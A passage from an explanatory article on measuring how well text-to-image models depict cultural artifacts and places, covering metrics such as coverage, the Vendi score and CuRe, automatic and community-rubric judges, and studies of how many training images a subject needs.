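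Adding one nonsensical picture at 30 raises recall to 5/6, because its nearest neighbour is 28.5 away and its ball therefore includes four of the photographs. Coverage stays at 3/6. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses coverage because recall is sensitive to outliers like this one.

Basu and colleagues measured precision and recall for images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early version of the model. They generated 250 images for each pairing of a thing and a country and found moderate to high precision but near-zero recall. The images clearly lacked variety, though recall can be very low for a tightly clustered set even when its coverage is moderate.

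### The Vendi score

The Vendi score needs no photographs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a population. Take $n$ pictures and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical pictures and 0 for completely different ones. Put the similarities into an $n\times n$ table $K$, divide it by $n$, and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which are never negative and sum to one. Then

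$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $0\log 0$ counts as 0. Take four pictures that form two identical pairs with nothing in common between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The sum is $\log 2$, so the score is 2. Four identical pictures would score 1, and four completely different ones would score 4.

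The score doesn't measure whether the pictures are accurate. A hundred varied pictures of the wrong kind of pot would score higher than a hundred similar pictures of jebenas, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

The Vendi Score also responds weakly to uncommon pictures. A set of 90 identical houses and 10 identical houses of a completely different kind scores only 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions with an adjustable order $q$ and recommends values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. At $q=0.1$ the same 100 houses score 1.90. The version with infinite order gives 1.11 and is better for detecting duplicates.

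### Comparing regions with DIG In

Hall and colleagues applied several of these measures region by region. For this they needed photographs from known places. GeoDE contains pictures of everyday objects that residents of six world regions took themselves, and the researchers kept 27 objects with 180 photographs for each object in each region. From Dollar Street, whose photographers sought out poor and remote places, they used 95 objects in four regions. In May and June 2023 they prompted five text-to-image systems with the object alone, the object and a region, or the object and a country, and then calculated three indicators:

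- **Region Indicator.** Precision and coverage for all the objects in a region together.
- **Object-Region Indicator.** Precision and coverage for a single object in a region, such as stoves in West Asia.
- **Object Consistency Indicator.** CLIPScore between the picture and the object's name alone, even if the prompt also named a place. A picture of African scenery with no bag in it should score badly for "bag in Africa". Hall and colleagues report the score at the tenth percentile because an average would hide such failures.

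With GeoDE as the reference dataset, images from prompts that named a region tended to have lower precision and coverage for Africa, East Asia and West Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Adding the region's name to the prompt also made the results worse for most models. But with Dollar Street as the reference, adding the name improved the results for Africa. The researchers suggest this is because Dollar Street's photographs of poorer settings look more like the models' stereotyped images of Africa.

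A high score therefore means that the pictures resemble the chosen photographs, which may not represent the region well. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) uses the same Region Indicator and balanced GeoDE photographs, so its scores need the same caution.

### CuRe and the effect of extra description

Rege and colleagues measure how much a model's pictures change when the prompt gives more information, which avoids the expense of finding good photographs of hundreds of rare subjects. If the pictures change a lot when the prompt adds that banku is a kind of dumpling, the model probably hasn't learned the word "banku".

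The CuRe dataset has 300 artifacts from 64 countries, drawn from Wikimedia's database of linked facts. There are 50 in each of six areas: food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Each artifact has a name, a country and one of 32 narrower categories. In one example, a prompt with only the name "banku" produced an image of a bank. Adding "Ghana" produced a man, and then adding the category "dumpling" produced food.

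The first score compares pictures from the name, $I(n)$, with pictures from the category, $I(c)$:

$$\phi_{PS}(n)=\text{sim}\big(I(n),I(c)\big)$$

This is the score that put pierogi at 0.83 and banku at 0.49. It compares generated pictures only with one another, so it doesn't measure accuracy. A second score measures how far the similarity rises when the prompt includes the category as well as the name:

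$$\Delta\phi_{PS}=0.5+\phi_{PS}(\{n,c\})-\phi_{PS}(n)$$

If adding "dumpling" raises banku from 0.49 to 0.80 and pierogi from 0.83 to 0.85, the second score is 0.81 for banku and 0.52 for pierogi. The lower score for pierogi suggests that the model already knew that dish.

CuRe also includes an image–text score, which averages how well the picture matches the artifact's name and how well it matches the artifact's category and country. CuRe's diversity score is the average visual difference between pictures from prompts with more and less information. A low value is good here too, because it means the extra words changed the picture little.

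The main weakness of this approach is that a picture can move closer to the category without becoming correct. Rege and colleagues showed the picture from the fullest banku prompt to someone who identified as culturally Ghanaian, who said it looked like a generic dumpling.

### How well the scores match people's ratings

To test the scores, Rege and colleagues hired three people from each country who identified with its culture. They rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how likely they would be to find it in their country and how closely it resembled four real photographs. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these ratings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the ratings put the pictures in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation.

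| Score | Likely in my country | Resembles the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference photographs (DINOv2) | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| CuRe: name against category (DINOv2) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| CuRe: change when the category is added (DINOv2) | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Picture against the artifact's name (SigLIP 2) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Picture against "culturally relevant to" (SigLIP 2) | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| CuRe: image–text score (SigLIP 2) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
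| PickScore | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Vendi score | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CuRe: diversity score | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Lower is better for the CuRe scores with negative values, so a strong negative correlation is a good result. CuRe's scores perform nearly as well as the methods that need photographs and require far fewer resources. But no score in the table exceeds 0.27 on the question about the rater's own country. CuRe's change score also did not work for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its correlations were all close to zero.

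The Vendi score failed partly because Rege and colleagues calculated it for a whole category. Every dumpling image therefore received the same value, so the score couldn't separate good images from bad ones.

Malakouti and colleagues tested the scores on pictures of social activities, such as greetings, weddings and games. Raters from 11 countries judged how well the pictures showed the activity in their country. The correlation with their ratings was 0.10 for CuRe, 0.15 for PickScore and −0.08 for ImageReward, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o as a judge. CuRe was designed for objects, so activities were a hard test for it.

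Nayak and colleagues had people in ten countries rate 3,637 pictures, with three ratings for each, and compared automatic metrics with those ratings. UnifiedReward, an open model trained to judge images, and VIEScore best matched the ratings of how well a picture fitted the prompt, including its unstated cultural expectations, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.30. TIFA and CLIPScore did worse. Every metric correlated poorly with the ratings of image quality, and DeQA, a model built to judge quality, had a correlation of about zero.

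These numbers look better given that people also disagree with each other. The correlation between human raters was 0.38 for fit with the prompt in Nayak and colleagues' study and 0.58 in Malakouti and colleagues'. The best judges therefore agreed with people about four fifths as much as people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the judges are nearly as good as a person from the culture. Two raters may disagree because their tastes or experiences differ, while a judge may disagree with both because it has never learned what the object looks like.

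### When the judge hasn't learned the subject either

Like a CLIP filter, an automatic judge trained on very few images of jebenas (Ethiopian and Eritrean coffee pots) may score a picture of a teapot as highly as a picture of a jebena. Testing more pictures doesn't help, because the judge repeats the same error, which researchers can't detect from the score.

Rege and colleagues read Gemini's explanations for its scores and found that they often missed details specific to a culture and sometimes included invented ones, especially for countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran. One explanation described a picture of Chuseok, a Korean harvest festival, as accurate to Chinese culture.

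They also describe a related problem, generative entanglement, in which the judge and the generator may share training data. When they used a CLIP model trained on LAION, SDXL scored 0.255 and DALL-E 3 scored 0.219. With OpenAI's original CLIP, the scores were 0.230 and 0.222. Stable Diffusion models also learned from LAION, and the researchers suspect that the overlap inflated these models' scores.

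Nayak and colleagues checked whether VIEScore's written reasons matched the faults that people had pointed out. Four language models rated the match at 2.19 out of 5 on average, and the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these ratings by hand. Giving the judge the same detailed guidelines as the human raters raised the match to 2.37 and the correlation with people's ratings from 0.30 to 0.32. Training helped more. UnifiedReward reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from, even though the extra training didn't focus on culture. Some of the judges' weakness therefore comes from too little training in judging images, and better training could reduce it without adding cultural knowledge.

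More recent work trains models specifically to judge cultural fit. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) tests such a model on pairs of CulturalFrames pictures and counts how often it gives the higher score to the culturally preferred one. Guessing would be right half the time. Because the test only compares the two pictures with each other, a model can choose correctly even when both are wrong.

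Malakouti and colleagues tried separating cultural knowledge from looking at the picture. Language models first wrote a list of details to expect for each activity in each country, covering the setting, clothing, objects, actions and layout. A vision-language model then described the generated picture without judging it, and software matched the two lists. The resulting score is

$$\text{FAITH}=\frac{A+(1-H)+(1-E)}{3}$$

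where $A$ is the share of expected details that appear, $H$ is the share of details in the picture that match nothing on the list, and $E$ measures how much more strongly the picture shows stereotyped elements than real photographs do. If six of ten expected details appear, two of eight details in the picture match nothing, and $E$ is 0.05, the score is $(0.60+0.75+0.95)/3$, or 0.77.

With this method, the correlation between the small open model InternVL3 and human ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.47, matching GPT-4o. The method depends on language models having learned about the activity from text, and raters marked 90 percent of the listed details as correct. The researchers took the activities from Wikipedia and an online guide called Cultural Atlas, so all of them were already documented in English. For less documented customs, the language models could have no reliable details to list.

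### Rubrics written with communities

People who use an object can supply the missing knowledge. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues held online workshops with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, 8 people from Kerala and 9 from Tamil Nadu. Each group discussed two objects. Participants looked at generated pictures and photographs or heard them described, said which they would show to the public and why, and then listed what a good picture needs.

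The researchers turned the answers into 48 yes-or-no criteria for the six objects, and a picture had to meet all of its object's criteria to pass. For a guide cane, a mobility aid held diagonally across the body, the criteria include a long straight shape, white sections, a tip at the bottom and no resemblance to a wooden walking stick. Participants said that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so a picture that confuses the two leaves out something particular to blind people's lives.

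GPT-4o wrote rubrics for comparison with the communities' rubrics. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille, required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user can't see. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's.

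Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the community rubrics to 50 generated pictures of each object. A researcher who had worked with the community applied the same rubrics by hand. The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with that researcher.

| Object | Researcher accepted | GPT-4o accepted | Agreement | Agreement if all rejected |
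|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 78 to 88 percent agreement with the researcher is weak evidence that it judges the pictures well, because the researcher rejected most of them. For four of the six objects, rejecting every picture would have matched the researcher more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also accepted only 22 percent of the pallanguzhi pictures that the researcher had accepted.

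GPT-4o applied some criteria well and others badly. It agreed with the researcher 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent of the time on whether braille dots formed a valid cell, 43 percent on the shape of the boat's stern and 46 percent on the material of the drumhead. Participants considered many of the features it missed highly important. Even a good rubric therefore doesn't ensure that the judge can recognise the features it lists. GPT-4o is an older model, and Johnson and colleagues didn't try to optimise its instructions, so a current judge may do better.

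### Disagreement within a culture

Workshop participants disagreed about 33 percent of the pictures. Blind and low-vision participants couldn't agree on whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so Johnson and colleagues left that criterion out. They acknowledge that dropping disputed criteria can favour the dominant view within a community.

People sometimes also judge images by what they want others to see. Braille notetakers can have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard, so a picture of either would pass an accuracy test. But participants preferred pictures with braille keys, partly because they wanted to encourage public spending on accessible technology.

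Large rating studies show similar disagreement. Nayak and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. They found 0.32 for fit with the prompt, so raters disagreed about two thirds as much as they would have by chance. Averaging their marks produces a neat number but hides whether everybody found a picture mediocre or half of them found it offensive.

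Most studies also use nationality as a stand-in for culture. CuRe assigns each artifact to one country, and Nayak and colleagues generally recruited people who were born and raised in a country, held its nationality and still lived there. These rules exclude emigrants and their children, and they don't ensure that a rater knows a particular tradition. Johnson and colleagues point out that people in Tamil Nadu wouldn't generally know the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from neighbouring Kerala, so a rater chosen only for being Indian could easily accept a wrong picture of it.

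### The case for "thick" evaluation

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that better scores won't fully solve these problems, because cultural representation has no single correct answer to measure against. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between a thin description of a wink, which records that somebody closed one eye, and a thick description, which explains what the wink meant to the people involved. Similarly, a thin evaluation checks whether a picture contains the right objects, while a thick one examines what the picture means to the people it depicts.

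Qadri and colleagues worked with 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India. Participants wrote their own prompts, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and individually commented on the resulting pictures before discussing them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good" representation. Participants judged pictures on many grounds, drew on their own experience, and developed their views in conversation and in response to how others portray their cultures. A crowdworker giving a single score out of five can't express most of this.

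The study also questions the categories that researchers choose in advance. Many tests measure diversity by skin tone, for example, but skin tone may not be an important social distinction in the place depicted. Religion may matter more, and its social meaning varies by country. Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India.

A developer can't hold a four-hour workshop for every community each time a model changes, and the discussions don't produce a number that shows whether the new version is better. Qadri and colleagues still consider thin measures useful for judging a picture's physical accuracy. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, likewise combine factual checks against outside sources with human judgements of whether an answer is appropriate. They warn that those judgements depend on having a diverse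 group of raters, and that using AI to judge AI is circular without strong safeguards.

Johnson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to decide where workshops are most needed. A language model drafts a rubric, and a few people from the community check it. If they find little to correct, as might happen with the Kasavu saree, developers can start from the draft. If the draft includes a visual display on a device for blind people, developers need to talk to the people who use the device.

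## How many training images a subject needs

Two approaches to estimating how many training images a subject needs have produced quite different results. Udandarao and colleagues found that models do better on a concept each time its frequency in the training data multiplies, with no clear point at which more images stop helping. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found that Stable Diffusion starts to imitate a face or an artist's style after a few hundred images. Both studies compared different subjects in finished models, so neither directly shows what would happen if a developer added pictures of one subject.

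### Ten times the images for each equal gain

Udandarao and colleagues describe a log-linear relation, in which the average score $A$ depends on the concept frequency $n$ like this:

$$A(n) = a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

Here $b$ is the gain in accuracy from multiplying the number of images by ten. Suppose, for illustration, that $a=10$ and $b=15$. Accuracy is then 40 percent for a concept with 100 images, 55 percent with 1,000 and 70 percent with 10,000. The first gain of 15 points takes 900 extra images, the second takes 9,000, and a third would take 90,000. In general, a gain of $g$ points requires $10^{g/b}$ times as many images. The formula has to fail eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

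The evidence is clearest for CLIP models, which recognise images but don't generate them. The table shows average accuracy on 17 classification tests for two models trained on LAION-400M.

| Concept frequency in LAION-400M | Smaller model (ViT-B-32) | Larger model (ViT-L-14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| 10 to 100 | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.0% | 76.7% |

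For these models, the accuracy gain from each tenfold increase in a subject's training images grows from about 4 points to 9. The larger model is about 12 points more accurate however many images a subject has, but it gains almost the same amount from extra images.

For models trained on the two smallest datasets, accuracy dips for concepts that appear more than 10,000 times. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this happens because very common words are often ambiguous, like "watch" and "fly", or cover many different things, like "dog".

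### The test on 24 image generators

To test image generators, Udandarao and colleagues took prompts from eight existing test sets: CUB200 (birds), COCO (everyday scenes), DrawBench, PartiPrompts, Winoground, Daily-DALLE, a set on detecting objects, and a set on relations between objects. They treated every noun in a prompt as a concept, counted how often it appeared in LAION-Aesthetics, and scored four generated images per prompt.

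The 24 models had between 0.4 and 4.3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. At least 16 were versions of Stable Diffusion, including four that differed only in the strength of a safety setting, so the study had fewer than 24 independent tests. A few of the others, such as GigaGAN and DALL·E Mini, weren't diffusion models.

Predicted aesthetic scores rose roughly with the logarithm of concept frequency. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, showed a similar trend. Human ratings from HEIM, an existing benchmark of image generators, were less consistent.

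An aesthetic score doesn't measure whether an image shows the right subject. If a model is prompted with "jebena" and generates a handsome teapot instead of an Ethiopian coffee pot, the image can still score well. The choice of dataset may also have produced part of the trend. LAION selected the images in LAION-Aesthetics for their high predicted aesthetic scores, so subjects that look good in photographs, such as mountains, are probably more common there than in the full web data. Generated images of mountains would probably also score well, so frequency and score could rise together even if the model had learned every subject equally well.

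The test also provides little evidence about the long tail, because most nouns in these prompts are common. Udandarao and colleagues say that the high frequencies make the trend less pronounced. All the nouns in a prompt also receive the same image's score, so a badly drawn hat can lower the score for "man". Not all of the models were trained on LAION-Aesthetics; minDALL-E, for example, was trained on Google's Conceptual Captions. Because frequencies in different web datasets are correlated, this mismatch probably adds noise without creating a false trend.

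The researchers' own human study provides better evidence. They collected the names of 50,000 people from Wikidata, a public database, and found about 10,000 of them in LAION-Aesthetics captions. They sampled 360 people across the range of frequencies and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a "headshot of" each. Six participants compared the results with a reference photograph and judged whether the picture was accurate, answering "yes" (1 point), "somewhat" (0.5) or "no" (0). Average accuracy again rose with the logarithm of frequency.

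This study measured whether the pictures showed the right person, and one person's face is presumably about as hard to draw as another's. But the study was small, only a tenth of the pictures had more than one rater, and the researchers counted names in captions without checking who was in the photographs. It also tested only people, and dishes or tools may need a different number of training images.

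### "Let It Wag!"

Udandarao and colleagues turned their 290 rare concepts from LAION-400M into a test called "Let It Wag!". The most frequent of these, partridge and bank swallow, each appear 9,489 times. The test has separate parts for recognising and generating images.

The researchers collected about 130,000 photographs from Flickr and two search engines, removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand. They used only photographs posted after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data. All 40 CLIP models they tested recognized these photographs less accurately than those in ImageNet. The paper's text gives the drop as up to 20 points, but its full results include many larger gaps, up to 36.8 points.

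Larger models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on "Let It Wag!". Six models, all trained on LAION's 2-billion-pair English dataset, ranged from 151 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The smallest scored 66.6 percent on ImageNet and 41.8 percent on "Let It Wag!", a gap of 24.8 points. The largest scored 80.1 and 63.5 percent, a gap of 16.6 points. A model trained on a better-filtered dataset, DataComp-DFN, scored 71.9 percent on "Let It Wag!", 11.5 points below its ImageNet score.

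The number of images a subject needs therefore depends on the model. Part of the narrowing may occur because the larger models have less room to improve on ImageNet. The tests also differ in more than rarity, since many of the rare birds, snakes and aircraft look so alike that they would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of photographs.

Udandarao and colleagues tested only three image generators on the rare concepts: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a variant of Stable Diffusion. In the examples they inspected, the models often drew only part of an aircraft or the wrong type, and they misrepresented activities such as pizza tossing and cricket bowling.

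The researchers also compared the 25 rarest concepts with 25 of the most frequent ones. They used an image encoder to compare each generated picture with a set of real photographs, 100 for each concept. A picture passed if the closest photograph showed the right concept. The pass rate for rare concepts was 13 percentage points lower than for common ones with SDXL, 11 points lower with Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 points lower with Dreamlike Photoreal. When a picture could pass if any of the five closest photographs showed the right concept, the gaps were 16.8, 10.4 and 9.4 points.

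These results do concern the subject of the picture, but they cover only 50 concepts and have the same problem with lookalikes. A nearly correct picture of a red-necked grebe may be closest to a photograph of another water bird. The gap was largest for SDXL, the newest of the three models, so the narrowing found in the CLIP models does not appear here.

### Whether frequency is the cause

A model may do well on a common subject for reasons other than the subject's frequency in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues ran two checks for such reasons, both on CLIP models.

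The researchers first checked whether frequent concepts do well because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They started with 200 million LAION pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test data. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pairs was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with concept frequency. Second, they tested models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million machine-made images and captions with a different mix of concepts. These models showed the same relation.

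These checks make it less likely that near-copies or some peculiarity of web data explains the trend in CLIP, but they don't show the same for generators. They also don't account for the difficulty of the subject, because neither check changed a concept's frequency while keeping everything else about it the same. Dogs are common and have a familiar shape, while a rare aircraft may differ from similar aircraft only in its number of engines.

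The plots also show averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, and they omit groups with very few concepts. A smooth line through averages can hide large differences between subjects. If half of the concepts with 1,000 images score 90 percent and half score 20 percent, the plot shows 55 percent. Frequency may therefore predict the average for many subjects well but still be a poor guide to how a model will draw a single subject such as a jebena.

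### How Verma and colleagues estimated a threshold

Verma and colleagues wanted to know how many images of a person or an artist's work a model needs before it can imitate them, partly because the answer matters for privacy and copyright claims. The ideal experiment would train many models that differ only in the number of training images of one subject. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a subject with 100,000 available images, so they instead compared different subjects within existing models.

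They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists, and tested Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. The method has four steps:

1. **Count the images.** Find every LAION caption that contains the name, then use a face or art-style recognition model to check the pictures against up to ten reference images. On average, only 60 percent of the pictures showed the person or style named in the caption.
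2. **Generate pictures.** Use five prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of" and the person's name, with 200 random seeds each. This gives 1,000 pictures per subject.
3. **Score the imitation.** Calculate the average cosine similarity between the recognition model's features for the generated pictures and for the training pictures.
4. **Find the jump.** Put the subjects in order of image count and run PELT, a standard algorithm for detecting changes in the average of a sequence. The first change is the imitation threshold.

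With a single change, the last step amounts to choosing the position $k$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i\le k}(s_i-\bar s_{\text{before}})^2+\sum_{i>k}(s_i-\bar s_{\text{after}})^2$$

where $s_i$ is the imitation score of the $i$-th subject in the ordered list and the two $\bar s$ are the average scores before and after the split. PELT allows several changes and adds a penalty for each, so that it doesn't split the list at every small fluctuation.

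| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper summarises these thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although three of the tests gave a figure below 200. Fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the threshold. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the imitation scores, and the threshold correctly predicted whether a celebrity was recognisable in 82.5 percent of cases. For art, a single expert rated 20 styles and agreed with the threshold on 19.

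### How firm the threshold is

Estimating the effect of more training pictures of one person by comparing different people requires three assumptions. Verma and colleagues state all three, but their results give reasons to doubt them.

- **Subjects of the same kind are interchangeable.** A celebrity with 300 images should show how well the model would imitate another celebrity if it had 300 images of that person. The researchers tested this by comparing subjects whose counts differed by less than ten, and found average differences in score close to zero. But some of these averages are negative, so positive and negative differences must have cancelled out. The average could be near zero even if individual pairs differed a lot.
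- **Nothing else affects both the count and the score.** Politicians had a lower threshold than celebrities, and the researchers suggest that this is because politicians had about twice as many photographs showing them alone. If solo photographs also become more or less common as fame increases, they could distort the threshold.
- **Every image contributes equally.** Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 imitates her poorly. She is alone in only six of them.

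Counting errors can also make a subject look like an exception. Thandiwe Newton seemed to need unusually few images, with good imitation from only 172, but the count rose to 12,349 when the researchers included her earlier professional name, Thandie Newton.

The algorithm may also report a threshold where none exists. If six subjects score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the scores rise steadily, but splitting them in the middle cuts the sum of squared differences from 17.5 to 4. Unless the penalty is large, the algorithm reports a jump. The celebrity scores stay near zero at low image counts before rising, which supports some kind of starting point, but the exact figure of 364 depends partly on the method.

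The thresholds for celebrities and politicians differ by a large margin, with the lower one (234) 36 percent below the higher one (364). Verma and colleagues still treat them as similar, and take that as evidence of accuracy, because the difference is tiny compared with a dataset of billions.

The higher thresholds for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are also hard to interpret. The researchers suspect its different text encoder is the cause, but the size of the dataset could also play a part. They counted images for this model in LAION-5B, which is about 2.5 times as large as the English dataset, so 364 images make up a smaller share of it. If only a subject's share of the data mattered, the thresholds should have been about 2.5 times as high. They were 1.2 to 1.7 times as high, so the smaller share could explain the increase only if the number of images also matters.

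### Why a pay phone may need more images than a celebrity

Samuel and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1. Classifiers recognised only about half of its pictures of ImageNet classes with fewer than 10,000 caption mentions. Many of those classes had thousands of mentions, far more than Verma and colleagues' threshold of 527 for celebrities. Several differences between the studies help explain the discrepancy.

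Samuel and colleagues counted captions without checking the pictures. A caption that mentions a "pay phone" may belong to a street scene or an advertisement for phone cards. Such mismatches probably don't explain the whole gap, because even if only one mention in five came with a useful picture, 5,000 mentions would leave 1,000 useful pictures. Some classes in the group may also have had only a few hundred mentions, which would pull down the average.

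The studies also set different standards for success. Samuel and colleagues counted a picture as a success only if a classifier chose the right class out of 1,000. Verma and colleagues looked for the number of training images where average similarity first rises clearly. They treated two faces as the same person at a similarity of 0.46 or more, and even the best-imitated celebrities averaged only about 0.5. Their threshold number of images therefore marks where imitation begins, and a model may need many more to draw the person reliably.

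How much a subject varies in appearance probably also affects how many images it needs. Pay phones differ in shape, colour and surroundings, while a person has one face, and Verma and colleagues' prompts asked for close-ups. Training photographs of Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with and without hair and a beard, but the generated pictures all showed a bald, middle-aged man with little or no beard. To avoid penalising this, the researchers compared the generated faces only with the ten most similar training photographs, which made the task easier still. A few hundred images may be enough for a model to learn one look but not the real range.

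Stable Diffusion's frequent errors on some bird species more likely come from confusion with more common relatives. Variety within a species doesn't explain them, because adult birds of one species can look very much alike.

Steady average gains and a sharp threshold for each subject can also both be real. Suppose the subjects' thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 100,000 images. A third of the subjects succeed at 1,000 images, two thirds at 10,000 and all of them at 100,000. The average rises by 33 points with each tenfold increase, as the log-linear formula predicts, even though each subject goes from failure to success all at once.

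### Experiments and newer models

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) varied the number of images directly, using small synthetic images in which one coloured shape partly covers another. Their full dataset had 54 combinations of colours and shapes, with 1,000 images each. They gradually removed images containing one colour or shape, added others to keep the total constant, and trained a new model each time. Success rose sharply once the number of images with that colour or shape passed a low threshold, which was similar for different colours and shapes.

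This is causal evidence that scarcity can make a diffusion model fail, and that the change can be sudden. The sharp rise appeared when the researchers steered the model by adding a vector, computed from example pictures, to the encoded prompt or to a middle layer of the network. Steering left the model's weights unchanged. As the data got worse, ordinary prompts failed much sooner than steering did. A model may therefore need fewer images to learn what something looks like than to draw it when a user types its name. This could also help explain why classes with thousands of mentions fail.

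Harder tasks also need more images. In Jeong and colleagues' balanced scenes of spheres and cubes, 1,000 pictures of each position were enough for models to learn position, but learning to count took about 10,000 pictures of each object count. Models trained on only 200 pictures of each count scored almost perfectly, but mainly by memorising the pictures.

More training on the available examples doesn't always help. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 pictures with realistic backgrounds. The model became more accurate at positioning objects but less accurate at producing the right number of them, even though the training loss fell in both cases.

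Jeong and colleagues tested a newer generator, the original Stable Diffusion 3 from 2024. They found a correlation between how often LAION captions mention a number and how accurately the model draws that many objects. Larger groups are also harder to draw, so the correlation doesn't establish that frequency is the cause.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) applies Udandarao and colleagues' counting method to combinations of objects that never appeared together in the training data. The frequency of the individual objects predicted how well CLIP models handled the new combinations, but this result is again limited to models that match images with text.

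Outsiders can't count the training images behind the commercial systems of 2026. They can still compare the pictures these systems generate of common and rare subjects, but a system that searches the web before generating a picture might get a rare subject right even if its training data included no images of it.

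## What models draw when a prompt leaves details open

The prompt "a photo of an engineer" leaves open the person's gender, age, clothes and surroundings, so the model fills them in from what it learned from pictures with similar captions. If 70 percent of those pictures show men, a model that matched the proportions in its data would draw a man in about 70 of every 100 images, while one that always produced the most common result would draw a man in all 100.

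Many models fall in between and draw, say, 95 men. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's images are more skewed than its training data.

### How 70 percent can become 95

The training loss doesn't ask for this exaggeration, because a network that predicted the noise perfectly would reproduce the 70 percent. Guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling, can produce it. Imagine that there are only two possible pictures of an engineer, one of a man and one of a woman, and that both are equally common in the dataset as a whole. In the formula for ideal guidance, the overall frequencies then cancel, and the guidance scale $s$ becomes an exponent on the odds:

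$$\frac{\text{men}}{\text{women}}=\left(\frac{0.70}{0.30}\right)^{s}$$

Without guidance ($s=1$), 70 percent of the pictures show men. At $s=3.5$ the share is 95 percent, and at 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it is 99.8 percent.

Guidance favours whatever is more common with the prompt than without it, which isn't always the majority. If 80 percent of all pictures in the dataset showed men, but only 70 percent of those of engineers did, a guidance scale of 3.5 would cut the share of men among generated engineers to 38 percent.

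Real networks follow the formula only roughly, but an experiment supports the general direction. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) generated 15 images for each of 45 random prompts at several guidance scales, using the same seeds every time. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested, stronger guidance made the images cover fewer of the prompt's possible meanings.

### Places

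The largest survey of geographic defaults dates from the time of DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion models. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) showed 540 people in 27 countries pictures of ten common things, including houses, roads, kitchens, weddings and flags. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected that thing in their own surroundings. The prompts for the default pictures named only the thing.

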